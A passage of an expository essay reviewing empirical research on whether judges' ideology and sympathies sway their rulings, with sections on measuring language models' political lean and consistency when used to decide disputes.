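Some evidence does suggest that votes reflect policy preferences rather than a method of interpretation. Kellogg Insight's *Supreme Court Justices Become Less Impartial and More Ideological* describes how Jörg Spenkuch and two colleagues analyzed more than 8,500 cases since the Second World War and found that the effect of a justice's ideology roughly doubled when that justice's vote decided the case. A theory of interpretation should give the same answer whether or not the vote is decisive. But votes are decisive only in close cases, where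 the law is often least clear, so unclear law could account for part of the increase unless the analysis fully separates its effect from that of casting the decisive vote. To the extent that the effect is real, strategic voting explains it at least as well as reasoning shaped by a motive the justice hasn't noticed.

### Values that the law invites

The law sometimes requires judges to use their own values, though the attitudinal model treats law and values as competing explanations for their votes. The US Constitution forbids "unreasonable" searches and "cruel and unusual" punishments. To apply these words, a judge must decide how much privacy matters compared with catching criminals, or how much suffering is too much. Harry Edwards, a federal appeals judge, and the law professor Michael Livermore have raised this objection to statistical studies of judging. If two judges weigh privacy differently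 and so vote differently on a search, a study will record an effect of ideology, even though both did what the law required.

The influence is unlawful when the rule leaves no such judgement to make. If a statute requires an appeal within 30 days and makes no exceptions, a judge cannot lawfully accept a tenant's appeal on day 31 out of sympathy for tenants. The influence is also unlawful when the judge applies a permitted value unevenly. A judge who thinks privacy deserves strong protection may exclude evidence from an illegal search of a drug dealer's car. If the same judge admits evidence from an identical search of a banker's car because the judge thinks bankers deserve less sympathy, the decision rests on sympathy for the defendant instead of privacy.

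A score built from votes combines all of these. To separate them, an auditor has to read the governing rule, decide what judgement it permits, and use matched pairs of cases that differ only in who benefits.

### The search for legal constraint

In 1999 Spaeth and Segal concluded that justices are "rarely influenced by stare decisis", the practice of following precedent. According to Bartels (2009), critics replied that this conclusion relied on an outdated, mechanical idea of following precedent. Doctrines often tell judges which facts to consider and how hard to press the government for a justification, without dictating who wins. A study that tests only for dictated results will miss that kind of influence.

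Richards and Kritzer (2002), in *Jurisprudential Regimes in Supreme Court Decision Making*, looked directly for the influence of precedent on justices' votes. They accept that justices have political attitudes and create the doctrines themselves. But they argue that a major precedent, or a group of related ones, can change which facts matter to later votes, and they call such precedents a jurisprudential regime. Their example is a pair of 1972 free speech cases about protests near schools, *Chicago Police Department v. Mosley* and *Grayned v. Rockford*. These cases established a distinction between rules that single out speech for its content, such as a ban on picketing that exempts labour disputes, and content-neutral rules, such as a ban on all loud noise beside a school.

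If this distinction constrained the justices, it should have influenced their votes more after 1972 than before. *Jurisprudential Regimes and Supreme Court Decisionmaking*, a follow-up on cases about religion, describes the general test as estimating how much weight each fact carries and seeing whether the weights change at the new precedent. Richards and Kritzer checked for such a change with a Chow test, a standard way to assess whether one set of weights fits two periods as well as separate sets do. They concluded that content-neutrality appeared to govern the area.

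Jeffrey Lax and Kelly Rader objected in *Legal Constraints on Supreme Court Decision Making* (2010) that the test treats every vote as an independent observation. The nine justices hear the same facts and arguments in each case, so their votes tend to move together. At the extreme, if all nine votes always moved together, a study with 100 cases and 900 votes would have only 100 independent observations, and its true margin of error would be three times as large as the test indicates. Random differences between the two periods can then look like the effect of a precedent. Lax and Rader used a test that allows for the correlation between votes and found little evidence that the precedents had changed votes.

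Kritzer and Richards replied in *Taking and testing jurisprudential regimes seriously* that the Chow test was only one part of their analysis. They had also compared the split at the chosen precedent with splits at other points, and had required the changes to fit what the precedent said. The comparison is a useful safeguard, since a real regime should produce a larger break than an arbitrary year would. The second requirement is weaker, because a researcher who has already seen a pattern can often find a legal explanation for it. The 1972 regime remains plausible but not firmly established.

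Bartels found that strict scrutiny reduced ideological voting in free-speech cases, while lower levels of scrutiny allowed a great deal of it. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a restriction serves a compelling purpose and is narrowly drawn, and it usually loses. Lower levels demand less and leave more to the judge's sense of balance. Kunda's theory predicts this difference, because a directional goal has more effect when a respectable argument is available on both sides. But justices also decide which level of scrutiny applies, and ideology may already have influenced that choice.

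*Does Legal Doctrine Matter?* (Bailey and Maltzman, 2008) compares Supreme Court justices with politicians, who care about the same policies but do not have to follow precedent. Presidents and members of Congress often state publicly which side of a case they favour, and these statements can show what a vote on policy alone would look like. If a justice usually agrees with a group of conservative senators but disagrees with them when the Court is asked to overrule a precedent, that is evidence that precedent has some influence on the justice. Bailey and Maltzman used this approach to study adherence to precedent, judicial restraint and a strict reading of the free-speech clause. Their later book, *The Constrained Court* (2011), reports that important legal doctrines have influenced every justice since 1950, though to differing degrees.

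This is the best evidence in the debate that law and policy both matter, because it measures policy preferences outside the Court. Its weakness is that politicians speak to voters. A senator may denounce a ruling she privately thinks is correct, and the gap between her position and the justice's would then reflect her campaigning as well as the justice's respect for precedent.

### Language models on the justices' scale

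Researchers can place language models and justices on one scale by having the models vote on the same cases as the justices. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, did this with 1,749 Supreme Court cases, which in the study's current version run from 2006 to 2026. They told each model to pretend to be a Supreme Court judge, gave it a description of the case, and usually had it answer only "Side A", "Side B" or "Neither". They combined the answers of 40 language models with the votes of 16 justices and estimated everyone's position with a one-dimensional statistical model of the kind described above. They used Scalia to fix the conservative end of the scale and Ginsburg to fix the liberal end.

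The resulting chart shows 32 models and 15 justices. It leaves out Sandra Day O'Connor, who took part in only 12 of the cases, and the models that answered "Neither" more than half the time. Every model shown falls to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, two moderate conservatives. GLM 5 Turbo and GPT 5.4 Mini are among the models nearest the centre, while four small models, including Llama 3.2 1B, fall to the left of Ketanji Brown Jackson.

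Most models agreed with Democratic and Republican appointees at similar rates, partly because so many cases were unanimous or nearly so. The individual votes therefore do not support the conclusion that language models are liberal judges. Aldahoul and colleagues also measured how often each voter switched between the two camps, using a variance that is 0 for a voter who always sides with one party's appointees and 1 for a voter who splits evenly. The median justice scored 0.30, equivalent to siding with their own camp about 92 percent of the time. The median model scored 0.99, equivalent to a split of roughly 55 to 45. A model's position therefore summarises a much weaker pattern than a justice's position does.

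The scale places Brett Kavanaugh, Amy Coney Barrett and Neil Gorsuch closer to the centre than Roberts and Kennedy, which few observers of the Court would accept. This may be because models outnumber justices by more than two to one, so the pattern of agreement among the models helps define the scale. The justices' individual votes were available for only 1,444 of the cases. The other 305 allow comparisons among the models but no direct comparison with a justice.

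A model's position depends on the role it is given. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models when it acted as a judge or a legislator, but among the most liberal when it answered survey questions as a voter. When Aldahoul and colleagues removed the instruction to pretend from the survey, the model stopped choosing sides altogether, so they call the positions "role-conditioned". Their detailed checks on wording used survey questions rather than court cases, so it is less certain how well the judicial positions would hold up if the prompt were reworded.

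The survey answers are the study's closest equivalent to Segal and Cover's editorials, because they measure a model's expressed politics without using its votes on cases. All the models gave answers on the Democratic side, about as consistently as strongly partisan voters, but their votes on cases were less consistent. The attitudinal model predicts that someone with strong, consistent policy views will vote accordingly, and these AI models mostly did not. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that the liberal or conservative side of a court case is rarely obvious from its description. If so, a model that identified the political stakes more easily, or had the full briefs, might vote more consistently.

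Memorisation is a more serious problem. The Court's opinions are public, and newspapers, law firms and students write about them at length. A model trained on this material may recognise a case and repeat the result, or the view of most commentators, without weighing the arguments. A model that repeated the result would appear to agree with whichever justices were in the majority, while one that repeated the commentators' view would reflect their politics.

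Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) show in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* that this is a realistic concern. They searched five large collections of training text for documents about 32 prominent Supreme Court cases. One collection contained 206 documents about *Baze v. Rees*, a 2008 case on lethal injection. They had a language model rate how strongly each document supported the Court's decision, and asked eight models for their views on the cases. The models' views closely followed the leanings of the training text but did not correlate strongly with American public opinion.

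This correlation doesn't prove that the documents caused the answers, because it comes from only 32 cases and the exact training text was available for only two of the eight models. Aldahoul and colleagues found signs of a different source on survey questions. In three families of models, the versions trained only to predict text were near the political centre in most comparisons, and further training to follow instructions moved all of them to the left. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' answers and the data used in that later stage. The two studies used different models and questions, and both stages of training may contribute.

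An auditor can reduce the memory problem by using only cases decided after a model's training data ends. The cases from 2025 and 2026 already meet this condition for the older models in the study, so comparing those models' positions on earlier and later cases would show how much recognition matters. Invented cases are safer still, but the justices have not voted on them, so an auditor could not use them to place models and justices on the same scale.

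A model's position on the scale gives an auditor a starting point. If a company replaces one model with another and the position moves sharply under the same prompt, the new model is resolving disputes differently, and the auditor should find out which disputes and why. The position cannot explain the difference, because a model may fall on the left for several reasons: it favours certain parties, it reads rights broadly for everyone, or it has absorbed law-review commentary. A position based on the Supreme Court's hardest questions is also weak evidence about routine work. A model to the left of Kennedy might still apply a 30-day deadline identically to tenants and landlords. To check that, an auditor would have to give it late appeals from both.

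## Comparing judges who get similar cases

If one judge rules for tenants twice as often as a colleague, the colleague may have heard tenants with weaker cases. The US federal courts of appeals, one level below the Supreme Court, mostly avoid this problem because they assign appeals more or less at random to panels of three judges. Over many cases, each judge gets about the same mix of strong claims, weak claims and likeable parties, including differences that nobody recorded, so a lasting gap between judges' average results must come from the judges.

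The gap also has to be too large for luck to explain. Two identical judges who each decide 100 evenly balanced cases will differ by 14 percentage points or more about one time in twenty. If each decides 10,000, a gap of 1.4 points or more is just as likely.

Random assignment of cases does not show which traits of the judges lead them to decide differently. Researchers usually label a judge by the party of the appointing president, but presidents don't choose judges at random. Republican and Democratic appointees may also differ in age, career or theory of interpretation, and any of these could contribute to a gap between the two groups' decisions.

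Case assignment is not perfectly random, because judges withdraw from cases that pose a conflict of interest and semi-retired judges have a say in when they sit. Cohen (2024), in *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, notes that two studies found such departures to be small and unrelated to what researchers measure. Lu and Chen (2024), in *Motivated Reasoning in the Field*, know of no direct evidence that party affects assignment, and add that lawyers file their briefs before they learn who the judges are. Departures from random assignment bias comparisons between judges only if they are linked to case outcomes, for example if judges hostile to immigrants could avoid the weeks when immigration appeals come up.

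### Votes on the environment

The appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, reviews many decisions by federal agencies. In *Environmental Regulation, Ideology, and the D.C. Circuit*, Revesz (1997) compared how the court's judges voted in challenges to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Industry groups typically argued that the agency had gone too far, while environmental groups argued that it had not gone far enough.

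*The Identity of the Judge*, a draft coursebook chapter, reports that between October 1986 and August 1993, Republican appointees voted to reverse the agency in 44 percent of industry challenges and Democratic appointees in 26 percent. In environmental challenges, Republican appointees voted to reverse in 32 percent and Democratic appointees in 61 percent. A judge who merely distrusted agencies would have voted to reverse often in both kinds of case.

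Only the environmental gap was statistically significant in that period. The differences ran in the same direction in all ten periods Revesz examined, but neither gap was statistically significant in the four periods from the 1970s. Revesz also found that the party of a judge's two colleagues predicted the judge's vote better than the judge's own party did.

Harry Edwards, then the court's chief judge, replied that its judges mostly reached principled decisions by deliberating together. He also objected that Revesz had ignored unpublished rulings, which are nearly always unanimous, but the coursebook points out that Revesz had searched for them. *Judges, Ideology, and Policy in the Administrative State* (2001) poses a stronger challenge, because it applied a different method to cases in which the same court sent EPA rules back to the agency, and its results "contrast sharply" with the studies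 that found partisan voting.

### Chevron and the whistleblower

The Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* created a doctrine whose influence on judges researchers could test. Under *Chevron*, courts reviewed an agency's reading of a statute in two steps. If Congress had clearly settled the question, the court applied what Congress said. If the statute was ambiguous, the court had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even one the judges would not have chosen. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, but the old cases still show how judges treated a rule that often required them to accept policies they disliked.

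A panel that disliked an agency's policy could exploit the first step by declaring the statute clear. In 1995, three Republican appointees struck down an EPA rule requiring renewable additives in gasoline. They held that the statute plainly ruled out the requirement, although its text let the agency consider energy needs and environmental effects. Cross and Tiller use this example in *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (1998), but they accept that no single opinion can prove that judges evaded the doctrine, so they looked for a pattern across cases.

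The study covered about 170 D.C. Circuit decisions from 1991 to 1995. It classified the agency's position as liberal if an industry group was challenging the agency, and usually as conservative if a public interest group was. The table shows how often panels deferred to the agency.

| Panel | Agency's policy suits the majority's party | Agency's policy goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges from one party | 10 of 14 (71%) | 7 of 21 (33%) |
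| Two from one party, one from the other | 37 of 44 (84%) | 47 of 76 (62%) |

When deferring to the agency went against the majority's politics, panels were almost twice as likely to defer if they included a judge from the other party. Cross and Tiller call this judge a whistleblower. The lone judge wants the agency to win and has the doctrine on their side, so they can threaten to write a dissent exposing the majority's failure to follow it.

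Cross and Tiller checked whether two judges give some ground to a third for the sake of harmony. If they do, the lone judge should also make the panel less likely to defer when the agency's policy suits the majority. In those cases, mixed panels deferred slightly more often than one-party panels, though the difference was well within chance.

The majority can outvote the whistleblower, so it is less clear why it gives way. The Supreme Court reviews very few appeals and was conservative at the time, so Republican majorities had little reason to fear reversal, yet they often deferred to liberal agency decisions. Cross and Tiller think it more likely that a colleague makes the majority notice that it has been reading the statute to suit itself, which would be a remedy for motivated reasoning. The counts would also fit a fear of exposure, but that would restrain only a judge who was knowingly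 evading the doctrine.

The counts are also small. If four of the 21 cases in the top right cell had gone the other way, the rate there would be 52 percent, and most of the effect would disappear. When Cross and Tiller controlled for other factors, the general effect of a one-party panel was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09).

### Equal deference on average

In *Do Judges Make Regulatory Policy?*, Miles and Sunstein (2006) collected 253 published opinions from multiple appeals courts, issued from 1990 to 2004, on legal interpretations by the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board. In the cases that applied *Chevron*, Democratic and Republican appointees both upheld the agency 64 percent of the time, so an auditor who compared only those overall rates would have found no difference between the two groups.

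Democratic appointees voted to uphold 74 percent of liberal agency decisions and 51 percent of conservative ones. Republican appointees voted to uphold 60 percent of liberal decisions and 70 percent of conservative ones.

This pattern helps tell politics apart from legal method, which vote scores could not do. Judges who believe that statutes usually have a plain meaning seldom find the ambiguity that triggers deference, so they should overrule agencies more often, whichever side the agency took. Sincere belief in plain meaning therefore cannot easily explain deference that varies with the politics of the agency's decision.

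The gap was widest on one-party panels. Democratic appointees voted to uphold 86 percent of liberal agency decisions on all-Democratic panels, and Republican appointees voted to uphold 51 percent on all-Republican panels. On mixed panels, the figures were 70 percent for Democratic appointees and 65 percent for Republican appointees. Some of that narrowing is automatic, because judges on a mixed panel vote on the same cases and seldom dissent. But mixed panels also upheld decisions at a rate between those of the two kinds of one-party panel, so their members were influencing each other. The 86 percent figure is imprecise because it comes from only 42 votes in fourteen cases.

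In *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (2004), Sunstein and two other colleagues had already reported the same amplification in areas such as affirmative action and sex discrimination. Lu and Chen found that divided panels also produce more dissents and less partisan wording.

### Ordinary appeals

These studies chose subjects on which the political parties were likely to disagree. Cohen's study is much broader, and its published version (2025) covers about 640,000 appeals-court decisions from 1985 to 2020, most of them unpublished and routine. In the 2024 version, Cohen picked out about 550,000 cases in which one side looked weaker, such as a prisoner suing officials, an immigrant facing deportation or an individual in a dispute with a company.

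After adjustment for the circuit, the year, the type of appeal and other factors, the weaker party won 13 percent of the time before three Republican appointees, 14 percent with one Democratic appointee on the panel, 16 percent with two, and 20 percent with three. In immigration cases, the weaker party's win rate rose from 7 percent before an all-Republican panel to 19 percent before an all-Democratic one.

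A preference for reversing lower courts would favor weaker parties, who bring most appeals, but it cannot fully explain why Democratic appointees side with them more often. Cohen tested this explanation using appeals brought by the stronger side. In criminal cases and in disputes between individuals and institutions, panels with more Democratic appointees were less likely to reverse when the stronger side had appealed. In civil cases against the federal government, party made no clear difference to such appeals. Cohen did find signs of a preference for reversal in cases between equals.

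The overall effect is large in relative terms, since going from 13 to 20 percent is an increase of about half. In absolute terms it is seven cases in a hundred, and even all-Democratic panels ruled against the weaker party four times out of five, as one would expect from Tamanaha's balanced realism. But the relative effect was nearly the same in civil cases without an obvious ideological subject.

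Trial courts may differ from appeals courts. *The Identity of the Judge* describes a 1995 study in which Orley Ashenfelter and two colleagues examined civil rights and prisoner cases, including those that settled, in three federal districts. They found that the judge's party did not predict results. A sample from three districts in a single year could easily miss an effect as small as the one Cohen found, but the result is a reason not to assume that findings from appeals courts apply to all courts.

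Cohen's figures also complicate the whistleblower idea, because they show that a lone judge from the other party does not have a fixed effect. Adding one Democratic appointee to a Republican panel moved the result by about one point, while adding one Republican appointee to a Democratic panel moved it by about four.

### The parole board's lunch

Assigning cases to judges at random makes it fair to compare one judge with another, but comparing a judge's morning decisions with their afternoon decisions also requires the order of the cases to be random. The best-known study of tired judges got this wrong, or at least drew stronger conclusions than its data supported.

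In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Shai Danziger and two colleagues examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli parole judges, who took two meal breaks a day. Prisoners won about 65 percent of the time at the start of a session. The rate fell almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65 percent after the break. The result became famous as proof that a judge's rulings depend on when the judge last ate.

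Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard soon replied that the order of cases was not random. They interviewed people who worked with the board and learned that it tried to finish one prison's cases before each break, and usually heard prisoners without lawyers last. Those prisoners won about 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for prisoners with lawyers. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained when they accounted for whether prisoners had lawyers.

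On those figures they had a point, because a gap of 20 points cannot produce a fall of 65. But in 2016 the psychologist Andreas Glöckner found another source of the fall. Favourable rulings took longer than unfavourable ones, so if a judge avoids starting a long case just before a break, the last cases in a session will mostly be quick refusals. Glöckner's simulations showed that this could produce a sizeable decline even if hunger and fatigue had no effect. Fatigue may still have played some part, but nobody can measure how much from these data.

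### Disparity and error

Even a clean comparison shows only that judges reach different results in similar cases. People often infer from this disparity that the law allowed either result, or that somebody made a mistake. Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, distinguishes the disparity from both inferences and argues that data on judges' decisions can support limited conclusions about all three.

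The difference between two judges' grant rates shows only the minimum extent of their disagreement. Suppose two judges receive asylum claims at random, and one grants 70 percent while the other grants 40. If both had decided every claim, they would have disagreed on at least 30 percent. They could have disagreed on as many as 90 percent, if the second judge refused nearly all the claims the first would have granted and granted all the claims the first would have refused. Equal rates don't show that judges are consistent either, since two judges who each grant half their claims might agree on every claim or on none.

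If each claim has one right answer, then at least one judge is wrong whenever the two disagree, so their error rates must add up to at least 30 percent. Their acceptance rates alone cannot show whether the generous judge accepts bad claims, the strict judge rejects good ones, or both. If the law leaves some claims open, the judges can disagree about those without either being wrong.

The same reasoning applies to Cohen's results. All-Republican and all-Democratic panels would reach different decisions in between 7 and 33 percent of these appeals. Cohen takes no position on which side is right, and the data could not settle the question.

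### Giving every model the same case

An auditor of language models does not need to assign cases at random, because every model can decide the same file. The auditor can therefore count disagreements exactly instead of calculating a minimum and maximum. In the 99 Lemon disputes, Claude Opus 4.7 found for the customer 14 times and Opus 4.8 five times. From those totals alone, the two could have disagreed in anywhere from 9 to 19 cases. The Kleros team had both rulings in each case and counted 11 disagreements.

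Unlike a human judge, a model can also decide the same file twice without remembering the first attempt. This matters because a model may give different answers to identical text. If Opus 4.7 did so on several of the 99 files, some of the 11 disagreements would be noise rather than a difference between versions.

Case order stops mattering if the AI starts a fresh session for each file. If an office puts a day's files into one long conversation, earlier files can affect later answers, as with the parole board. Rerunning the files in a shuffled order would show whether the order changes any results.

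The choice of test cases is harder to correct. *The Identity of the Judge* describes David Law's study of asylum cases in the federal appeals court for the western states, where judges of both parties denied asylum far more often in unpublished decisions than in published ones. An auditor who built a test from published opinions would give the models too many winning claims, and probably too many close ones. Two models might disagree often on that test but hardly ever on an agency's daily work, or agree on the test but differ on a routine question it didn't include. A random sample of the agency's own files avoids this.

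### Panels of models

The simplest argument for using a panel of several models is that a majority can be wrong less often than a single model. If three models each err in 10 percent of cases, and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong in only 2.8 percent. If all three make the same errors, the majority will still be wrong in 10 percent, and the models' agreement will make those wrong decisions look more reliable than they are.

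Models from different companies may not be independent enough. Aldahoul and colleagues found a Democratic lean in every model's survey answers, which suggests that an auditor who wants the equivalent of a judge from the other party may not get one just by buying from another supplier. The lean does not prove that the models share errors in law, since their votes on cases were much less partisan.

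A panel can also be inconsistent when each of its members is consistent. Suppose three models rank three remedies for a broken contract. The first ranks repair above refund and refund above damages, the second ranks refund above damages and damages above repair, and the third ranks damages above repair and repair above refund. Each ranking is coherent, but a majority ranks repair above refund, a majority ranks refund above damages, and a majority ranks damages above repair. *Inconsistency on Multimember Courts* proves that making the individual judges on a human court more consistent can make the court less consistent.

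Whether a model could act as a whistleblower depends partly on how the panel works. Cross and Tiller's lone judge could argue with the majority before it ruled. A system that only counts three separate votes gives the dissenting model no chance to do this. If the models read one another's drafts, a dissent could expose a bad reading of the rule, but it could also persuade the others to abandon a good one. A dissent might also help a human arbitrator who saw it, even if the other models ignored it.

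The evidence from the D.C. Circuit concerns human judges, who have colleagues and reputations, so it cannot show whether models behave the same way, but it does suggest a test. An auditor could choose cases with a clear rule and give each one to a panel of models, with and without a model known to lean the other way from the majority. If that model acts as a whistleblower, its presence should make the panel follow the rule more often when the rule goes against the majority's leaning, and no less often when the rule favours it.

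## Experiments that change an irrelevant fact, on human judges

When courts assign cases at random, researchers can learn that two judges decide differently, but not which facts of a case influenced them. To find that out, experimenters write two versions of a case that differ only in a fact that the law treats as irrelevant. Each judge reads only one version, chosen at random, because a judge who read both would realize what the experiment was testing. Random assignment gives the two groups a similar mix of strict and lenient judges, so if their rulings differ by more than chance would explain, the changed fact is responsible.

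Each judge decides only one version of the case, so the experimenter can estimate how far the irrelevant fact shifts the average ruling but cannot tell which judges it swayed.

### The father and the hired killer

Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, ran six experiments of this kind on about 1,800 judges in the United States and Canada. Between 2008 and 2013 they gave talks with vague titles at judicial training programmes, and before each talk they asked the judges to rule on short hypothetical cases. The judges answered anonymously and did not know that the cases came in different versions.

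In one case, 508 judges read about a Peruvian man who had pasted a forged US entry visa into his own genuine passport. In the Ohio version, the judges had to decide whether this was "forging an identification card". Half of them read that he was trying to earn money for a liver transplant that his nine-year-old daughter needed to survive. The others read that he had been hired to track down someone who had stolen from a drug cartel. The reason for a forgery is not part of the offence, so it should not have affected the ruling.

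Forty-four percent of the judges who read about the father (102 of 234) found forgery, compared with 60 percent of those who read about the killer (154 of 257). The gap is 16 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 8 to 25 points. The method used to calculate this interval captures the true gap in 95 out of 100 such experiments. Because the interval excludes zero, chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap.

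Wistrich and colleagues infer that most judges would have ruled the same way for either man. That is probably right, though it assumes that few judges are harder on the father than on the killer. The judges who read about the father all read the same words, yet two of them picked at random would have given different answers about half the time. Whatever else divided the judges affected their rulings more than the man's character did.

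The federal judges in the group also sentenced the defendant, so they could lawfully show sympathy there, since a sentence may reflect motive. Among those who found forgery, the average sentence was 5.2 months for the father and 7.9 for the killer. Yet 19 of 39 federal judges (49%) found forgery in the father's case and 36 of 57 (63%) in the killer's, nearly the same gap as in the whole group. With only 96 judges, that gap could be chance, but the results provide no evidence that being able to show mercy in sentencing stops judges from letting sympathy affect how they read the statute.

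Experience on the bench did not reduce the gap either. It was 13 points among new judges and 16 among experienced ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. The judge's political party had no significant effect.

The table gives all six experiments. The first figure in the last column belongs to the first litigant named.

| Case | Judges who ruled | Litigants compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
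| Forged visa | 491 | Father / killer | 44% / 60% found forgery |
| Medical marijuana | 134 | Accountant, 55, dying of cancer / unemployed man, 19, with mild seizures | 84% / 54% dismissed the charge |
| Jail strip search | 106 | Student protester / armed robber | 84% / 50% ruled against the city |
| Credit card debt | 198 | Debtor who visited a sick mother / debtor on spring break | 52% / 32% cancelled the debt |
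| Workplace drug search | 295 | Marijuana user / heroin user | 44% / 55% admitted the evidence |
| Pollution | 371 | Local polluter / polluter from another state | Median punitive damages of $1 million / $1.5 million |

In the strip-search case, judges decided whether a city could search everyone entering its jail. The judges in the table read that the student or the robber was suing alone. Other judges read that the same person was suing on behalf of everyone arrested. In that version, support for the student fell from 84 to 65 percent, while support for the robber stayed at about half. Wistrich and colleagues suspect that the change made judges think about typical prisoners, whom the robber resembled and the student did not. This resembles Llewellyn's distinction between judging a type of situation and judging by the fireside equities. The evidence is only suggestive, because a difference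 that large between the two forms of lawsuit would arise by chance about 7 times in 100.

The drug-search result is weaker than the others. The first judges to read the case, New York administrative law judges, treated marijuana and heroin alike. Wistrich and colleagues then raised the value of the heroin from $4,000 to $15,000 and added a list of contacts at a local high school. The remaining judges treated the two drugs differently, but a result that appears only after researchers strengthen the material deserves less confidence than one they predicted and found at the first attempt. In another experiment, 53 Ohio appellate judges ruled on the strip-search policy with either an armed robber or a Catholic nun as the plaintiff. They favoured the robber slightly more often, but the difference was well within what chance would produce.

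Some of the changed facts may not have been irrelevant. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, point out that the marijuana statute protected people with a "serious or debilitating" condition. The accountant's cancer met that description, while the younger man's doctor had called his seizures mild and not debilitating. Wistrich and colleagues reply that the motion required judges to decide only whether a doctor's statement obtained after the arrest could count. But a judge who read the whole statute had a legal reason to treat the men differently, so the second-largest gap in the table is among the hardest to interpret. Both teams accept that the debtor's reason for travelling could be relevant to whether the debtor meant to cheat the bank.

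The objection does not apply to the forged visa case, because nothing in the statute made a sick daughter relevant. In *Why Choose?*, a reply to the six experiments, Maroney also accepts that they show judges' likes and dislikes swaying rulings that should rest on legal grounds. Maroney objects to the wider claim in the original paper's title, arguing that the experiments do not cover judicial emotion in general and that "heart versus head" is a false choice.

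### A war crimes appeal in 55 minutes

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) ran an experiment closer to a real appeal than that of Wistrich and colleagues, who used a one-page hypothetical that gave judges little law to work with and did not ask for reasons. Spamann and Klöhn gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes with the briefs, the agreed facts, the trial judgment, the statute and a precedent, and asked for a decision with short written reasons.

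The case came, with small changes, from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The head of a neighbouring country's army had sent ammunition, fuel and officers to an armed group in Bosnia, knowing that it was killing civilians. The trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The only question on appeal was whether aiding and abetting requires help that is "specifically directed" at a crime. Both sides agreed that his help was not specifically directed, so he would go free if the law required that.

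The *Online Appendix* (2026) to the experiment reproduces the two defendants' files. Borislav Vuković was a Serb who had mocked the tribunal and told it that his "only regret about the war is that too few of Serbia's enemies died". Ante Horvat was a Croat who had expressed deep regret at the bloodshed and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. Spamann and Klöhn also varied the precedent, using two decisions that a lawyer could find grounds to set aside. Some judges received a decision that helped the defence because it had mentioned in passing that specific direction was required. Others received one that helped the prosecution because it had rejected that requirement after a long discussion.

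The judges upheld Vuković's conviction 45 percentage points more often than Horvat's. The precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors surveyed about the experiment had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant.

### What 32 judges can establish

The votes listed in the appendix, together with the published gap, imply that 13 of 15 judges upheld Vuković's conviction (87 percent) and 7 of 17 upheld Horvat's (41 percent). The usual approximation for the margin of error on a gap between two proportions, p₁ among n₁ judges and p₂ among n₂, is

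margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

Here that gives

1.96 × √[(0.87 × 0.13)/15 + (0.41 × 0.59)/17] ≈ 0.29.

The confidence interval therefore runs 29 points either side of the observed gap, from about 16 points to about 75. The approximation is crude for groups this small, but it shows roughly how uncertain the result is. The defendant's character might have mattered slightly more than in the forged-visa case, or it might have decided the appeal for three-quarters of the judges.

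The appendix marks three votes as probable slips, because the judge's reasons support the opposite result. Correcting them would reduce the gap to about 40 points, with an interval of roughly 14 to 67.

The estimate of the precedent's effect is just as imprecise. About 61 percent of judges upheld the conviction when the precedent helped the prosecution, and 64 percent when it helped the defence. The margin of error on the difference is 34 percentage points, so a precedent for the prosecution could have raised the share of judges upholding the conviction by as much as 30 points without the experiment detecting it. The experiment therefore does not show that these judges ignored the law.

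Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. With 16 judges in each group, a gap has to reach about 35 percentage points before it clearly exceeds chance. If the true gap is 15 points, the experiment will usually miss it, and any gap it does detect will be at least twice the true size.

### Reasons that leave out the defendant

Spamann and Klöhn report that the judges' written reasons dealt with precedent, policy and other legal points and did not mention the defendants' characteristics. The appendix contains one small exception, in which a judge who upheld Horvat's conviction dismissed "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over".

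The judges found respectable arguments whichever side the precedent favoured. Three who voted to free Horvat discussed the precedent that helped the prosecution but did not follow it. One thought the question was still open, another saw the requirement implied in most of the other cases, and the third stressed that the earlier defendant had been at the scene of the crime. Four who upheld Vuković's conviction discussed the precedent that helped the defence but did not follow it. They typically said that the defence had quoted it out of context or that the passage was not binding.

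Both motivated reasoning and honest disagreement would produce this pattern. Two judges dismissed the defence's precedent in the same way and convicted the likeable Horvat. A reader who had all the opinions in Vuković's case but none in Horvat's would have no reason to suspect that the defendant's character had mattered.

Comparing the two groups shows the influence, but not whether the judges noticed it. They answered anonymously and had little to gain from hiding their sympathies, which slightly favours motivated reasoning over deliberate strategy as the explanation. But judges are used to writing legal reasons, and would probably leave sympathy out of them whether or not they had noticed it.

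### Seven countries and a car accident

Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, extended the war crimes appeal to 299 judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. They added a third precedent, which required an acquittal. It was a disguised version of the tribunal's decision in the real case, with the same facts, so it was as strong as a precedent can be.

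Even so, judges upheld the conviction only six percentage points less often with this precedent than with the one that favoured the prosecution. They upheld Vuković's conviction nine points more often than Horvat's. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6 times in 100, and its confidence interval runs from about zero to 18 points. The first experiment found a gap of 45 points, far outside that range.

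The follow-up is also not fully independent, because 29 of its 299 judges came from the original American session. If each country divided its judges about evenly between the defendants, those 29 account for roughly half of the nine-point gap. The other six countries would then average a gap of about five points, which could easily be due to chance. For this case, most of the evidence that a defendant's character sways judges still comes from that American session.

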